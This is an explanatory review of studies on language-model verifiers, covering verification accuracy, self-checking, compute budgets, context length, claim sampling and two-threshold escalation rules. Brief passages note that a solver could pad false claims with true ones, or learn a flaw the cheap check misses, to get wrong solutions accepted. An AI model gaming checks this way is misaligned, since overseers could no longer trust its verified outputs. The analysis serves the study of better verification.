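In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model then verified solutions by all 15, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.

Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers rejected wrong solutions, but they accepted fewer correct solutions on hard problems than on easy ones. Case studies suggest this is partly because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If their own answer to a hard problem is wrong, they may reject a correct solution.

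The solver's strength mainly affected how often verifiers caught mistakes. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every solver had made a mistake, so the drop was not due to strong solvers failing only on hard problems. Part of it could come from errors that the two Qwen models share, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak solvers contradicted themselves, while strong solvers made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

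Verifying a stronger solver's solutions can therefore add very little. Suppose Llama is right on 50% of problems and Qwen3 on 80%, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct solutions from each. Among the solutions it accepts, 75% of Llama's and 82% of Qwen3's are correct, so verification improves accuracy by 25 percentage points for Llama but only 2 for Qwen3.

The benefit of a better verifier also depended on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy as a verifier rose steadily with its ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest verifier tested was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so the results don't establish Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that making verifiers larger cannot overcome the basic difficulties of verification. They do show that replacing a weak verifier with a somewhat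 better one may achieve little if both are weak relative to the problem's difficulty.

### Verifying one's own solutions

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied whether verifiers do better on solutions by unrelated models. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

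A verifier's gain differs from its accuracy. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

Lu and colleagues use the gain to predict how much accuracy improves when a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts, but the prediction can be far too high. Suppose a solver is almost always right on half the problems and almost always wrong on the other half, and the verifier accepts all correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. In one round, 91% of accepted solutions are correct, a gain of about 41 points. But if the solver keeps trying, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong solution to nearly every hard problem, and the final accuracy is still about 50%. The gain describes the benefit only if the user gives up on problems whose first solution the verifier rejects. In experiments with up to ten attempts, the predicted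 and actual gains of 144 solver–verifier pairs were correlated, so the measure is still useful for ranking pairs.

Models gained least from verifying their own solutions, somewhat more from verifying solutions by other models in the same family, and most from verifying solutions by models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's text resembled their own.

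These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of relatedness from that of solver strength. A strong model that verifies its own work checks a strong solver's solutions, while the average over other families includes many weaker solvers. Weaker solvers make mistakes that are easier to catch, and their lower accuracy leaves more room for a gain. A fairer comparison would give each verifier related and unrelated solvers of equal accuracy.

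Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong models gain little from rechecking their own work: a solver that has already checked its answer is likely to have corrected the mistakes it can recognise. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

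Gains were larger for Sudoku, logical formulas and mathematics than for factual questions. A completed Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. Lu and colleagues add that matrix products have no shortcut for checking. Freivalds' check is such a shortcut, although the models may not have used it.

### Other ways to spend the same budget

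Each intermediate output takes computation to produce, and the verifier uses more to read it. The same computation could instead generate another solution, repeat a check or run a stronger verifier. A method that improves accuracy may therefore still be a poor use of a fixed budget.

Whether a generative verifier appears more efficient than a classifier can depend on whether researchers count solutions or all the generated text. Zhang and colleagues report that, on competition mathematics, a generative verifier needed only 5 solutions to match the accuracy a classifier reached with 32, or 6.4 times fewer. But the generative verifier also wrote 32 rationales for each solution, or 160 in total. If a rationale is about as long as a solution, it required about five times as much text as the classifier.

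Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, tested whether a use of verification that takes less computation helps models solve problems. They give the model an arbitrary answer, such as "1", and ask it to verify this answer before solving the problem. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People often answer hastily that the ball costs 10 cents. If the model first checks the answer $1, it finds that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. This is wrong, but the model has now written out both conditions, which makes it easier to find the right answer of 5 cents.

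Verifying first produced 46% more text on GSM8K, 37% more on competition mathematics problems and 22% more on graduate-level science questions. It outperformed ordinary step-by-step reasoning for all eight models in the main experiment, though by less on the science questions. Wu and Yao also report that it cut Gemini 3 Pro Preview's errors on the 198 science questions by about 30%, raising its accuracy to 94.9%. The difference is only about four questions, so it could easily be due to chance.

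In a repeated version, the model verifies its previous answer and solves the problem again, without seeing its earlier reasoning. At limited budgets on the competition problems, this beat both taking the most common of several separate answers and having a judge choose the best one. The algorithm's budget counts rounds, and verifying makes each round longer. Four rounds take about as much computation as five and a half plain attempts, so the comparison somewhat favours this method if the other methods were given the same number of rounds.

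Anchan and Sen work out when several short attempts beat one long attempt with the same total budget. Their theorem compares a majority vote with longer reasoning, and the same argument applies if each attempt produces a verdict. With a large budget, voting is better if most attempts fail together in a smaller share of cases than the model gets wrong however long its reasoning is. Such shared failures also limited the large committee's accuracy.

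In one numerical example, a short attempt fails 16.1% of the time, and unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8%. If the short attempts all copy the same result in 20% of cases and are otherwise independent, voting among them reduces the error rate to 3.2%, so voting is more accurate than longer thinking. If they all copy the same result in 80% of cases, voting reduces it only to 12.9%, so longer thinking is more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate when the attempts copy the same result in about 50% of cases.

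Comparisons of whole systems give mixed results. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent usually matched or beat a team with the same number of thinking tokens. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that compared six automated team designs with running one model several times and combining its answers. The single model did better on almost every test, often for less than a tenth of the cost. On a task with long tables of prices, however, an expert-designed team raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 for only 16% more. The expert gave each agent a separate part of the material, while many of the automated designs mostly produced repeated answers to the same question.

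A stronger verifier helps most when weak or moderately strong solvers attempt problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier made the largest difference in these cases. With strong solvers, or on very easy or very hard problems, neither verifier helped much. The study did not compare the verifiers at equal cost, so checking repeatedly with the smaller model might have been a better use of the money even where GPT-4o did better.

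### The cost of a longer context

Critiques, test logs and reasoning traces lengthen the text a verifier has to read, and language models often become less accurate as their context grows. A verifier that could ignore whatever it didn't need would not have this problem.

Anchan and Sen measured this by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, keep the running balance of a ledger. Each transaction added about 400 tokens to the conversation, and some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number. The model mishandled 2.7% of transactions when the context was shorter than 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was longer than 36,000. Some of this increase came from percentage fees, which the model gets wrong whenever it starts from a wrong balance. Without the fees, the rates were 2.1% and 68%.

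When up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose surrounded arithmetic problems, the model made about as many arithmetic errors as it did without the added text. But it left out the required answer line in 51 responses (25.5%), up from none. The number was still right in 47 of them, so a strict checking program would have rejected correct answers. A verifier with a long context may likewise reach the right conclusion but fail to report it in the required form.

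Starting again with a fresh context avoids this problem but requires a summary, which may leave something out. In the ledger experiment, a fresh copy of the model took over after every five transactions with a short note from the previous copy. Compared with a single conversation, this raised the share of ledgers in which the system handled everything except fees correctly from 50% to 69% with 20 transactions, from 6% to 24% with 50, and from 0% to 11% with 100. At 100 transactions, both systems wrote about the same amount of text, but the model read ten times as much in the single conversation. At 20 transactions, the fresh copies wrote twice as much because of the notes.

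Anchan and Sen also derive how long a task must be before fresh contexts pay. They measure losses as −ln of the probability of success, so that the losses from separate steps add up. Suppose each token of context adds a loss of λ to a step, each step adds k tokens, and each handoff costs h and requires a note of s tokens. A fresh context for every step is then better when the number of steps L satisfies

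L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

With the illustrative values h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and k = 400, splitting a proof helps only if it has at least 22 steps. A verifier should then read a ten-step proof in one context but split up a hundred-step proof. In the experiment, ledgers passed to a fresh copy every five transactions, and the measured losses implied that fresh copies would start to do better at 10 transactions. The shortest ledgers tested had 20 transactions, so the experiment confirmed that fresh copies did better beyond the predicted threshold but did not test the threshold itself.

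A verifier with a fresh context might also catch more mistakes than one that checks its own work in the same conversation, because it may share fewer of the solver's errors. Anchan and Sen make clear that this hypothesis is untested. A test would have to give the same verifier the same solutions in both situations. In Sion and April's work, a separate tester detected more faults than the builder's own tests did, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but the tester also worked from different instructions.

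If the hypothesis is true, it could determine whether a check is worth its share of the budget. Suppose a solver fails a step 10% of the time with the whole budget, but 13% of the time per attempt when part of the budget goes to a verifier and one retry. Suppose also that the verifier never rejects a correct step, catches half of the failures whose cause it doesn't share with the solver, and sends each one it catches back for the retry. If it shares the cause of 60% of failures, it catches only 20% of all failures, and the final failure rate is 10.7%, which is worse than using no verifier. If it shares the cause of 20%, it catches 40%, and the rate falls to 8.5%.

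### Checking a sample of claims

A verifier that can't afford to check everything may check a random sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence a successful check justifies. In their example, an output contains 40 claims, two of them false, and the verifier checks five. It misses both false claims if they are among the 35 that it doesn't check. The probability is

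(35/40) × (34/39) = 76%.

The general formula for n claims, f false ones and b checks is

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If a share p of outputs contains no false claims, the probability that an output that passes is entirely correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The table gives the results for five checks when half the outputs are entirely correct and the others contain two false claims each.

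| Claims in each output | Faulty outputs that pass | All outputs that pass | Passing outputs that are entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 20 | 55% | 78% | 64% |
| 40 | 76% | 88% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 94% | 53% |

Longer outputs pass more often because the two false claims make up a smaller share of the text. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of correctness. With 80 claims, it raises the probability that the output is entirely correct only from 50% to 53%. A solver can thus make a false claim more likely to be accepted by surrounding it with true ones.

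The verifier needs to check 5 of 10 claims, or 40 of 80, for an output that passes to be at least 80% likely to be correct. If accepting a faulty output does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the verifier should accept only outputs that are at least this likely to be correct. If it can check only five claims, it should therefore accept a 10-claim output that passes, but not a 20-claim one.

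The dilution is much weaker if the number of false claims grows with the length of the output. When a fifth of the claims in faulty outputs are false, the probability that an output is entirely correct after a pass falls only from 82% with 10 claims to 76% with 80. But the table does not account for the possibility that longer outputs are less likely to be entirely correct before any checks. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an output that passes five checks has a 49% chance of being entirely correct with 40 claims and a 22% chance with 80.

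Bańka and Chudziak confirmed their formula on artificial outputs assembled from two collections of labelled claims. Since they drew the samples at random and took every verdict from the labels, the results could hardly have differed from the formula. False claims in real outputs may be easier to spot, and a verifier can choose what to check. If the conclusion depends on only 6 of 40 claims, checking those 6 is more useful than checking 6 at random.

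### Accepting, rejecting or escalating

A verifier may also have a weak check that uses few resources but makes mistakes, and a reliable check that uses too many to run every time. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study a rule with two thresholds. The weak check gives each solution a score from 0 to 1. The rule accepts solutions above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends those in between to the reliable check.

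This is the best kind of rule if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of solutions with a score of 0.7 are correct. Suppose a reliable check counts as a loss of 1, a wrong acceptance as 10 and a wrong rejection as 4. For a solution with score w, the expected loss is 10(1 − w) from accepting, 4w from rejecting and 1 from the reliable check. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.9, and rejecting does when w is below 0.25. The scores must also distinguish between solutions. If half of all solutions are correct and every solution gets a score of 0.5, the scores are calibrated, but the rule sends every solution to the reliable check.

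Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as results come in. Suppose the rule should accept at most 15% of wrong solutions without a reliable check. Whenever the reliable check finds a wrong solution, the upper threshold rises by 0.85 units if the solution's score was above it and falls by 0.15 units otherwise. The two movements balance when 15% of wrong solutions score above the threshold. The lower threshold adjusts similarly to limit wrong rejections.

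The rule must also send a random sample of the solutions with very high or very low scores to the reliable check. Otherwise, if the low-compute check started to give high scores to wrong solutions, the rule would accept them all and nothing would reveal the problem. Because these random checks are rare, each one moves the thresholds further. If the rule checks one in ten high-scoring solutions, each check counts ten times as much.

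Kiyani and colleagues prove a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the problems, the solver or the cheap check. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong solutions that the rule accepts without a reliable check is at most

α + (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where α is the target, N the number of wrong solutions so far, η the step size of the adjustments and q the lowest probability of a random check. For α = 15%, η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 50% after 1,000 wrong solutions and 18% after 100,000. In experiments, the error rates settled near the target much sooner, but the formal guarantee is weak until the rule has processed many solutions.

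They tested the rule on small Sudoku puzzles, checking each digit as the solver proposed it. The table gives the results for different targets, each used for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

| Rule | Puzzles solved | Reliable checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Two thresholds, 20% target | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Two thresholds, 10% target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Two thresholds, 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
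| Two thresholds, 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Reliable check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With the 5% target, about two reliable checks per puzzle raised the success rate by 8.5 points over the weaker check alone. Using the reliable check every time took more than three further checks per puzzle and added only 2.1 points. The rule avoided fewer reliable checks on the hardest competition mathematics problems, where the weaker check's scores were less decisive. It solved 60% of these problems with 2 reliable checks per problem, while using the reliable check every time solved 63.5% with 2.8.

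The guarantee holds on average over all solutions, because the rule depends only on the score and not on the kind of problem. Suppose a tenth of wrong solutions contain a flaw that the quick check cannot detect, and all receive the highest score. The rule can meet its 15% target by accepting nearly all of these and about 6% of the other wrong solutions. A solver that learned to produce this flaw could get most of its wrong solutions accepted until the random checks raised the threshold.
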